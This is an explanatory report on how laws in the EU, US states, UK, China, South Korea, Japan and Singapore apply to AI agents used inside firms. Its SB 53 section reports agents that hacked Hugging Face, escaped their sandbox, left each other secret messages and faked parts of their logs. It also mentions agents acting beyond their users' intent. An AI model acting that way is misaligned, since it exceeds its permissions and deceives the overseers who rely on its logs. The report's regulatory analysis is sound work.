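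The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice about low-risk tasks in August, after an incident in which an agent did things its user had not intended. The guidance may also matter indirectly, because an authority investigating an outage under NIS2 could ask why a grid operator ignored advice that German and Dutch agencies helped write.

### Why health regulators care about factory software

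Health regulators look at what software does in making a product. If the program that controls a mixing tank sets the wrong temperature, or the one that stores test results for a batch of tablets loses a failed test, a patient may get a bad medicine. As with the grid standards, it doesn't matter that only employees use the software or that the manufacturer wrote it for its own use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to validate software they use in production or in their quality system. Since February 2026, its rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. That standard requires them to validate such software before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk.

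If a manufacturer's coding agent rewrites the program that inspects heart valves for cracks, the manufacturer would have to consider validating the program again, just as it would if an engineer had rewritten it. If the agent itself does part of the production or quality work, such as deciding which valves need a second inspection, the manufacturer must validate the agent too. Validating the agent is much harder because it may respond differently to the same valve.

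The FDA's rules for medicines raise the same problem as the grid's access rules. Manufacturers must ensure that only "authorized personnel" change master production records, which set out how to make each product. An agent is not personnel in any ordinary sense. It could probably draft a change for an authorised employee to make, but a manufacturer that let it edit the records on its own would run a considerable risk of breaking the rule.

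### Will the EU bar language models from critical uses?

Annex 11 of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines covers computers. It calls for manufacturers to validate their applications and follow a controlled procedure when making changes. The European Pharmaceutical Review calls AI in this field "somewhat of a regulatory grey zone", because Annex 11 was last substantively updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind.

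A new Annex 22 is meant to fill that gap. The July 2025 draft would have kept generative AI, including large language models, out of critical GMP applications because these models are probabilistic and can produce different outputs from the same input, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Critical applications are those that affect things like patient safety and product quality. The draft would still have allowed language models in less critical work.

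Whether the ban will survive is uncertain. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, opposition to a categorical ban was one of the main themes, and many respondents preferred rules based on the risk of each use. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to gather expert views while it reassessed the ban.

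EMA expected to publish the final version of Annex 22 by the end of 2026. But Scilife, which sells quality management software, points out that the inspectors' work plan only aims to give the European Commission a final text in the fourth quarter, and publication could come later. *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), an article from the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs, still described the annex as a draft on 19 October. Even the final version will be guidance. IntuitionLabs notes that the binding duties come from the underlying EU legislation. A manufacturer that ignored the annex would still have to explain to inspectors how it met those duties.

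If the ban stays, its effect on internal agents will depend on whether the agent works on the software or on the medicine. The ban would probably not prevent a coding agent from writing the program that controls a mixing tank. The finished program contains no language model and gives the same output for the same input, so the manufacturer can validate it like any other program. The ban would more clearly cover an agent that adjusts the tank's temperature during a batch, because the language model would then be making decisions that affect the medicine.

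Operations agents are harder to classify. An agent that restarts the server holding the batch records makes no decision about the medicine, but it could lose the only evidence that a batch failed its tests. A manufacturer could reduce that risk by letting the agent restart the server but not access the records.

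## What do US federal and state laws say about internal agents?

An ordinary American firm that runs a coding or operations agent on its own systems has almost no AI-specific duties. California's law on advanced AI expressly mentions internal use, but it covers only companies that train the most powerful models. Most other state AI laws protect people who are assessed with the help of AI, and the main federal commitments are voluntary. The remaining rules, such as NERC's grid standards, mostly apply whether or not a firm uses AI.

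### Which companies California covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning a company or person that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

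If the AI developer in the fourth example is that large, SB 53 applies as soon as training starts, even if the company never sells the model. So California avoids the EU's dispute over whether in-house use counts as placing a model on the market.

SB 53 does not cover the retailer, the bank or the grid operator, however large they are, because they buy their models. Fine-tuning a bought model would not change this. Whether a company is a frontier developer depends on the computing power it has itself used or plans to use, and a bank that fine-tuned a bought model on its own incident records would use a tiny fraction of the 10²⁶ operations required. The law does not cover the seller of the retailer's agent either, unless the seller trains frontier models itself.

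### What large developers must do about internal use

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. Several of the required topics concern models that outsiders cannot use:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally";
- how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft or tampering, including by insiders;
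- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", set an acceptable level of risk or require a person to approve an agent's changes. A developer could let its agent edit training code unsupervised if its framework explained how it manages the resulting risk. But the framework is enforceable once published. If a developer commits in its framework to having an engineer approve every change to the company's monitoring software, it breaks the law by letting the agent make a change without that approval.

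The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most accidents. The risk must be that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. An agent that misreads a ticket and wipes the company's research data does none of these, even if the data cost more than $1 billion to produce.

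SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report on each new model it "deploys", which means makes available to a third party, so a model used only in-house needs no such report. Instead, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. A yearly schedule would be hard to justify if the company switched its agents to a new model every few months.

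The public cannot read these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. According to a California Assembly analysis, one of the changes that softened the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures. State officials may therefore know what the agent in the fourth example can do, even though the company's customers and neighbours do not.

### Which incidents developers must report

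Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, whereas a report under NIS2 does not have to mention AI.

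Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour does not count.

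For the AI developer's agent, the likely results are these:

| What the agent does | Does the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a month of training data by mistake | No |
| Escapes the developer's control and causes an injury | Yes |
| Secretly disables a monitoring program during normal work | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | No, if nobody is hurt |
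| Breaks into another company and causes minor damage | Probably not, unless it also deceives its developer |

OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face was the first real test of these rules. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was partly because SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

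That interpretation of the exclusion is too broad. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack. According to Mission Local, an independent report later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer to undermine monitoring. The report appeared in late August, so the official did not have its published findings at the hearing. The better argument against reporting is that the behaviour did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. That is debatable, since about 700 agents joined the attack.

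The developer first judges whether an incident is serious enough to report, so the state may never learn of one that the developer considers too minor. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting members of the public report incidents and by protecting employees who raise concerns. However, its employee protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works with the agent but has no such responsibility would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

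The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the legislature cut from $10 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of turnover. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident seems to face no fine under it.

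Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger law. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

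More general laws may still apply when an agent attacks someone else. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer fraud law. Computer fraud laws deal with unauthorised access, so they are of little use when an agent deletes its own firm's database using permissions the firm gave it.

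### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it much closer to SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the RAISE Act also places its most significant duties on large frontier developers, so those duties again don't apply to the retailer or the bank.

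Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way. A New York framework must therefore also address internal use, and incident reports must state whether internal use was involved.

The amendments also align some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. "Deploy" is probably one of them, in which case using a model in-house would not count as deployment in New York either. The main consequence would be that a developer needs no transparency report for a model it uses only in-house, though its framework would still have to cover that model.

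New York may eventually go further than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department could use that power to specify what a framework must include about in-house agents, without new legislation.

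### Why Colorado's law misses agents that repair servers

Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws in May 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed the start from February to June 2026 while the law faced industry criticism and a challenge in federal court. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

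Unlike SB 53, the Colorado law covers firms that use AI without developing it. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas the law covers, including jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education, and says the tool must also process personal data.

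An operations agent can fail this test even when it affects thousands of people. Suppose the bank's agent takes down the loan application system for a day. Some applicants may lose the house they wanted to buy, but the agent has not assessed any of them or recommended that the bank refuse a loan. The test covers the software that scores the applications but not the agent that keeps it running. The agent might read applicants' personal data while repairing the system, but that alone would not make the repair a decision about them.

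As in the EU, a coding agent could come under Colorado's new AI law if a manager also used it to help make decisions about staff. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* confirms that the law protects employees and job applicants who live in Colorado. If the retailer used its agent's ranking of engineers to decide whom to promote or dismiss, it would have good reason to treat the agent as covered.

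Other states do little more to regulate internal agents. Duball finds that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, and an agent that only restarts servers falls into neither category.

### Montana's rule for critical infrastructure

Montana has a rule that comes closer to covering the grid operator's agent. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a firm that uses a "critical artificial intelligence system" to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognised standard, such as the AI risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rule covers users of AI, so it doesn't matter whether the operator bought or built the agent.

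The law is much less clear about which agents are "critical". The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) count a system as critical only if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but they do not define that phrase. If it means the same as in Colorado, the rule covers almost nothing, because software that controls a substation does not decide who gets a job or a loan. A court would have good reason to read the phrase more broadly, to include decisions such as cutting off a power line. The same definitions describe risk policies for infrastructure "controlled by an artificial intelligence system" as a compelling government interest, which suggests that the legislature wanted the rule to have some effect.

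The grid operator could still argue that its maintenance agent is exempt. Montana excludes narrow procedural tasks, as well as cybersecurity, database and networking technologies. It also excludes tools that communicate in natural language to inform users or generate content, if an acceptable use policy bans unlawful content. A language model that drafts code for engineers might fit that description. The operator's argument would be weaker for an agent that installs the code in a control room, because that agent does more than communicate.

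Even a covered operator has few duties. It must develop the policy "after deploying the system", with no stated deadline, so the agent could start work before anyone had written down its risks. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, so an operator that already has plans under NERC's standards might have nothing to add, although those standards do not cover an agent's judgement.

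The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* was much stricter as introduced. It would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control of infrastructure and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement. That requirement would have addressed the main danger of the grid operator's agent far more directly than a written policy does.

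### The White House Accord

The federal government has no comprehensive AI law, and its most prominent measure on internal controls is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

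The Accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives these:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

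Nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work.

The Accord commitment most relevant to in-house agents is to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. It followed several incidents in which models broke out of tests, so a signatory could hardly argue that it covers only released products. It fits accidents like the Kiro outage less well, because Kiro used access that Amazon had given it. Amazon also did not sign the Accord.

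Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. An auditor could still help by asking what a company's agents may change and who approves those changes. The company would then decide whether to act on the findings, which the public might never see.

Another federal measure, an executive order Trump signed in June 2026, deals mainly with release. It allows the government to examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before they become public. Newsday reports that participation is voluntary. According to the consulting firm EY, several developers had already agreed in May to give NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. Because the review period is counted back from public release, it has no defined start for a model that its developer never plans to release.

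### Federal agencies and NIST

The federal government's rules for its own AI bind only federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget issued the main rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. Under these rules, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide for human oversight.

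This test fits operations agents better than Colorado's because it includes the word "actions", while Colorado's depends on decisions about people. The memorandum also presumes that AI is high-impact when it controls safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and electrical grids. An agent that changes the control software of a federal dam could therefore count as high-impact, while one that fixes the layout of an agency's website almost certainly would not. A private grid operator could run the same kind of agent without having to follow the memorandum.

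In early 2026, NIST's AI centre started an initiative on technical standards for agents. It includes security and identity, meaning how a computer system identifies which agent is acting and on whose authority. Good identity standards would make it easier for firms to distinguish an agent's actions from an engineer's in their logs. NIST's standards are voluntary, but they can carry legal weight when a law refers to them, as Montana's does, or when a customer writes them into a contract.

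### Could Washington override the states?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not cancel any state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

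The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that Congress pre-empt state AI laws. Congress had not done so by July, and Duball described it as still at an impasse at the end of September, after earlier attempts at pre-emption. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the New York and Colorado laws are still due to start in January.

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the retailer and the bank would run their agents much as they do now. But the AI developer in the fourth example would no longer be subject to the only binding American rules written specifically for risks from its in-house models.

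## How do the UK and Asian countries treat AI used only inside a firm?

China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the UK have almost no binding AI-specific rules for an agent that works only on a firm's own systems. In China and South Korea, the main AI duties begin when a firm offers AI to others. Japan and Singapore also address firms that only use AI, but mostly through advice. In all five countries, the stronger duties come from laws on important computer systems, such as a power grid's, and fall on whoever runs the system.

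### China exempts AI that the public cannot use

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that they apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in China, and exclude research and internal applications. Under Article 2, in the unofficial translation that AGORA reproduces, companies, research institutes and other organisations may develop and use generative AI without following the measures, as long as they do not provide generative AI services to the public.

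This is nearly the opposite of the EU AI Act, which expressly covers a provider's "own use". A Chinese bank with an agent like the one in the second example would be exempt even though it built the agent itself. The AI developer in the fourth example would also be exempt as long as its newest model stayed in-house. Neither would need the security assessment that the measures require of public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023).

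The exemption should still apply to the retailer, because its agent generates nothing for customers on request. The case is slightly harder, though, because the agent changes a web shop that the public uses. If the retailer also let the agent answer customers' questions, the exemption would probably no longer cover the whole system. The seller of the agent has a weaker claim to the exemption, since the measures also count anyone who offers generative AI through a programming interface as a provider. It is debatable whether a seller with only business customers serves "the public".

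### Chinese security law still applies

The exemption covers only the generative AI measures. China's Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", which includes the owners and managers of networks and therefore almost any firm with its own servers. These operators must protect their networks from disruption and unauthorised access, prepare for emergencies and keep network logs for at least six months. Amendments in force since January 2026 added a passage on AI, but it mainly commits the state to supporting AI research and improving supervision, and requires little of a firm that uses an agent internally.

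The grid operator would have heavier duties if the authorities had designated its systems as critical information infrastructure. Regulations from 2021 require such operators to set up a dedicated security department, assess their risks at least once a year and check the backgrounds of staff in key security posts. As with the North American grid standards, it is hard to see how a background check could apply to an agent.

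China also has unusually strict rules for reporting accidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. These include incidents caused by human error and software defects as well as attacks. If the grid operator's agent disabled the control room at night, the operator might have to report the incident before an engineer had worked out what the agent did.

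### China's guidelines on agents

In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines specifically on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) says the guidelines are meant to standardise how agents are used and encourage their development. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the government wants 70% adoption across major industries by 2027.

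City News Service reports that high-risk sectors such as health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Users are to keep the final say over decisions and be able to see what an agent does.

The document's official title is "Implementation Opinions", as translated in a question-and-answer session with the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026). This is the usual name for a policy document that sets goals for officials, so it is less binding than City News Service suggests by calling it a set of regulations. Filing duties and mandatory standards would normally need further rules before a firm could violate them.

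It is also unclear how far the guidelines apply to internal agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China introduced the subject with phone assistants, assistants on other devices and cloud-based agents, and Xinhua calls agents "products and services". A recall makes sense for a phone assistant but not for an agent that a bank built for its own engineers. But according to the analysis site Geopolitechs, the document covers almost every major sector, including energy and finance, and China wants agents "deeply embedded into the real economy". That plan includes agents that run factories and power systems, so future standards for the energy sector could cover a grid operator's agent even if it serves nobody outside the company.

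China's newest binding AI rules would not cover coding and operations agents used only inside a firm. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reports that these rules, which govern human-like interactive AI, took effect on 15 July, and they place duties on the providers of those services.

### South Korea: operator or user?

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Unlike China's measures, the Act addresses infrastructure directly. It defines "high-impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in critical sectors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. These sectors include energy and drinking water. The law firm Baker Botts notes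 that the science ministry's guidelines give criteria and examples for each sector.

The grid operator's agent could well meet that definition, since a wrong setting could endanger people. But the duties fall on "AI business operators", and the grid operator is probably not one. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes two kinds, those that develop AI and those that use somebody else's AI to provide AI products or services to users. The grid operator provides electricity, so it seems to be only a user of the agent, while the company that sold the agent is the AI business operator.

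Critics in South Korea have attacked this result for uses of AI that affect individuals far more than coding and operations agents do. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that hospitals using AI for diagnosis, employers using it for hiring and banks using it for loans all count only as users, and do not have to explain how they use it. A bank that buys an agent to restart its servers should therefore count as a user too.

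The bank in the second example is a less straightforward case because it built its own agent. ZwillGen reports that "develop" includes modifying a system in a way that significantly affects its performance, and can include commissioning one from an outside firm while controlling its design. It also reports that the definition of an AI-using operator excludes internal use "for experimentation, testing or reference purposes". An agent that repairs live payment systems every night is not used for any of those purposes. A regulator could therefore argue that the bank has developed an AI system and provides it to its own staff.

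The argument is weak, because the Act treats users as people who receive an AI product or service, and a bank's engineers are more naturally part of the bank. The ministry's transparency guidelines support it slightly, because they exempt AI "used exclusively for internal business purposes", according to the Korean law firm BKL. That exemption would be unnecessary if firms with purely internal systems could never be operators. But it also suggests that the ministry has little interest in regulating internal systems.

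None of this is fully settled. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the ministry's guidelines as interpretive, not legally binding, and likely to change. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law journal article, discusses the line between operators and users as part of the ministry's effort to adjust the Act through rulemaking, so a later ministry could move the line again. BKL notes that a company unsure whether its AI is high-impact can ask the ministry to confirm whether it is.

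If the bank did count as an operator of high-impact AI, it would have to manage risks, protect users, prepare explanations of the system's results, keep records and ensure human oversight. These duties would apply only if its night-time agent fell within one of the Act's critical areas, which include loan screening but not payment systems as such. Breaches would have few immediate consequences, because the government has postponed fines for at least a year and the maximum is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

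The AI developer in the fourth example might have safety duties because the Act has separate rules for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. These rules also apply to AI business operators. A developer that already sells other models is clearly such an operator, but it could argue that it has no duties for a model it has not yet provided to anyone. That argument would not work under Californian law, which expressly mentions internal use.

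South Korea's separate law on critical information infrastructure requires organisations that run designated systems to look for vulnerabilities and plan how to protect those systems, whether or not they use AI. Its definition of an intrusion centres on hacking, malicious software and similar attacks, so the law is less useful when an authorised agent makes a mistake.

### The UK regulates the system's operator

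The UK has no general AI statute. In February 2026, the government said that existing rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety already apply to AI systems, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Parallel Parliament, the government was also asked that month about businesses that deploy autonomous agents. It replied that people must be more thoughtful as they delegate more complex and sensitive tasks, which does not require businesses to make any specific change.

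The UK rules most relevant to internal agents are the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which the UK adopted while it was still in the EU. They cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as larger cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces. These organisations must manage risks to the computer systems their services depend on and report serious incidents. The grid operator's agent works on such a system. The regulations do not cover an ordinary web shop, and the bank answers mainly to financial supervisors.

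The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026, would widen this regime. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take up the Bill again on 7 December. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects most of the new duties to take effect around 2028, after a consultation and further regulations.

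Data centres above certain thresholds will newly count as essential services, according to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* by the law firm Travers Smith. The Bill also brings in managed service providers, which look after other organisations' IT. In the version the government introduced in November 2025, a managed service involves ongoing management of a customer's systems through access to them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025).

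An outside company that used agents to monitor and repair the grid operator's servers would fit that description. It would be responsible for the security of its agents, just as it is for the security of its engineers' accounts. A company that only sells a coding agent probably would not fit, because the retailer's own staff decide what the agent works on. Sellers of operations agents fall between these two cases. If the seller hosts the agent, connects it to the customer's servers and lets it fix faults around the clock, the arrangement looks much like a managed service in which agents do the technicians' work.

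The two main reporting deadlines, 24 and 72 hours, will be the same as under NIS2. According to Business Quarter, the Bill also extends reporting to significant incidents that affect a system's security without immediately disrupting the service. Managed service providers, data centres and digital service providers must also tell customers who are likely to have been harmed. Travers Smith considers the Bill narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about security measures, so firms will have to decide for themselves how much access to give an agent, at least until detailed regulations appear.

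### Will British incident reports mention agents?

The EU's reporting rules let a firm report an outage without revealing that AI was involved, and the UK Parliament has discussed the same problem. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesperson, proposed that reports should state whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in an "autonomous or adaptive" machine-learning system. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that the proposal also covered failures whose effects were prevented or reduced.

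The government moved in the same direction after the summer's incidents with escaped agents. In October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could deal better with loss of control, including how to identify and report near misses, and was planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

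The amendment leaves its detail to later regulations. Its effect will depend largely on whether they define an AI incident by its cause or by the tools involved. A firm can dispute the cause, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, but it would have less to dispute if it had to report only whether an agent had made the change.

Until then, the most specific British material on agents is advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the National Cyber Security Centre recommended isolated environments, human oversight and tight access controls.

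### Japan asks firms to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, covers more of the AI used inside firms than the Chinese or South Korean rules do. It applies to businesses that use AI in their own activities as well as those that develop or sell it, so the retailer, the bank, the grid operator and the AI developer would all be covered. The Act imposes few duties on them. Businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient, and must cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the Act contains no fines.

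Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in 2024, give voluntary, practical advice to developers, providers and business users. They advise business users to keep to the uses that the provider intended, protect the data they enter and avoid relying on the output without human judgement. The ministries have since extended the guidelines to AI agents, with an emphasis on keeping people involved in important decisions.

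Japan also treats infrastructure differently. Its economic security law requires designated operators in sectors such as electricity, water and telecoms to submit plans to the government before they install certain critical equipment, which can include software, or outsource its maintenance. The law is meant to stop hostile outsiders from sabotaging infrastructure through suppliers, so it would affect an agent the operator bought more than one it built. If the supplier could control the agent remotely, letting it maintain the control room might count as outsourcing the maintenance.

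### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Of the five countries, Singapore has the most detailed guidance on agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought, so it covers internal agents regardless of whether internal use counts as supply or service. It describes the risk that an agent could disrupt connected systems, for instance by deleting production code.

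The framework has four parts. First, a firm should decide whether an agent suits the task and limit the tools and data it can reach. Second, the firm should make named people responsible and decide when a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse. Third, it should use technical controls, including tests before launch and monitoring afterwards. Fourth, it should train the staff who work with the agent.

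For the bank, this would mean testing whether the agent chooses sensible repairs and uses its tools correctly. Few binding laws in any country require such tests. The bank would also check whether human approval still works in practice, since the framework warns that people come to trust a system that has usually been right. This check addresses the rubber-stamping that Google's engineers expect.

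The framework is voluntary. Singapore's grid operator is bound by the country's Cybersecurity Act, which requires owners of designated critical systems to assess their risks every year, commission regular audits and tell the authorities about material changes to a system's design, configuration or security. Giving an agent write access to the control room could easily be such a change. But the Act defines a cybersecurity incident as something done "without lawful authority", so an owner would have good grounds not to report an accident caused by an agent that had permission to act. China would probably require the owner to report the same accident within an hour if it was serious enough.

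### The five countries compared

| Country | What triggers the duties | Agents used only inside the firm | Critical infrastructure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Offering generative AI to the public; under security law, running a network | Exempt from the generative AI measures, but security law applies | Extra duties for designated operators, including one-hour incident reports | Measures and security laws are binding; the 2026 agent guidelines are mainly policy |
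| South Korea | Providing AI products or services | Probably not covered, because the firm is a user | Energy and water are high-impact areas, but the AI duties fall mainly on suppliers | The Act is binding, with fines postponed; the ministry's guidelines are not binding |
| UK | Running an essential or digital service and, under the Bill, managing other firms' IT | Covered only as part of a regulated firm's systems | Covered since 2018; the Bill adds data centres and managed service providers | The 2018 regulations are binding; the Bill was not yet law in early December 2026 |
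| Japan | Using AI in business; under economic security law, running designated infrastructure | Covered, with little more than a duty to cooperate | Government screening of critical equipment and outsourced maintenance | The AI law has no fines and the guidelines are voluntary; the screening is binding |
| Singapore | Deploying an agent; under security law, owning a designated system | Covered by detailed advice | Risk assessments, audits and notice of material changes | The agent framework is voluntary; the Cybersecurity Act is binding |

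## Which agents does no AI-specific rule cover, and does it matter?

AI-specific law places almost no limits on what most coding and operations agents may do to live systems. This matters little for the bank, because financial rules already control changes to its systems. It matters most for the AI developer, because outsiders can examine its in-house agents only if the company lets them.

The table assumes that the three ordinary firms are in the EU and that the developer has staff there who use its agent.

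| Agent | Does the AI Act apply? | High-risk? | Main security duties | Must the firm report an outage? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's coding agent | Yes, the retailer is a deployer | No | GDPR; NIS2 only if the shop is also a marketplace | Rarely | None as a matter of routine |
| Bank's operations agent | Yes, the bank is provider and deployer | No | DORA | Yes, if it is major | Financial supervisor |
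| Grid operator's maintenance agent | Yes | Probably not under the Commission's draft; probably yes if a dangerous failure is enough | NIS2, perhaps also the EU's electricity code | Yes, if it is significant | National cybersecurity authority |
| AI developer's in-house agent | Yes, and the model rules probably apply too | No | Model duties on risk and security, probably | Only serious incidents involving the model | AI Office; evaluators the company invites |

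AI-specific rules leave an agent largely uncovered if it runs on a general-purpose model, has broad permissions on live systems, has no use listed in Annex III and makes no decisions about people. The AI Act still requires the firm to support its staff's AI literacy and sometimes requires the provider to tell people they are dealing with AI. But no AI-specific rule limits what the agent may delete, requires anyone to test its judgement or makes the firm report its mistakes.

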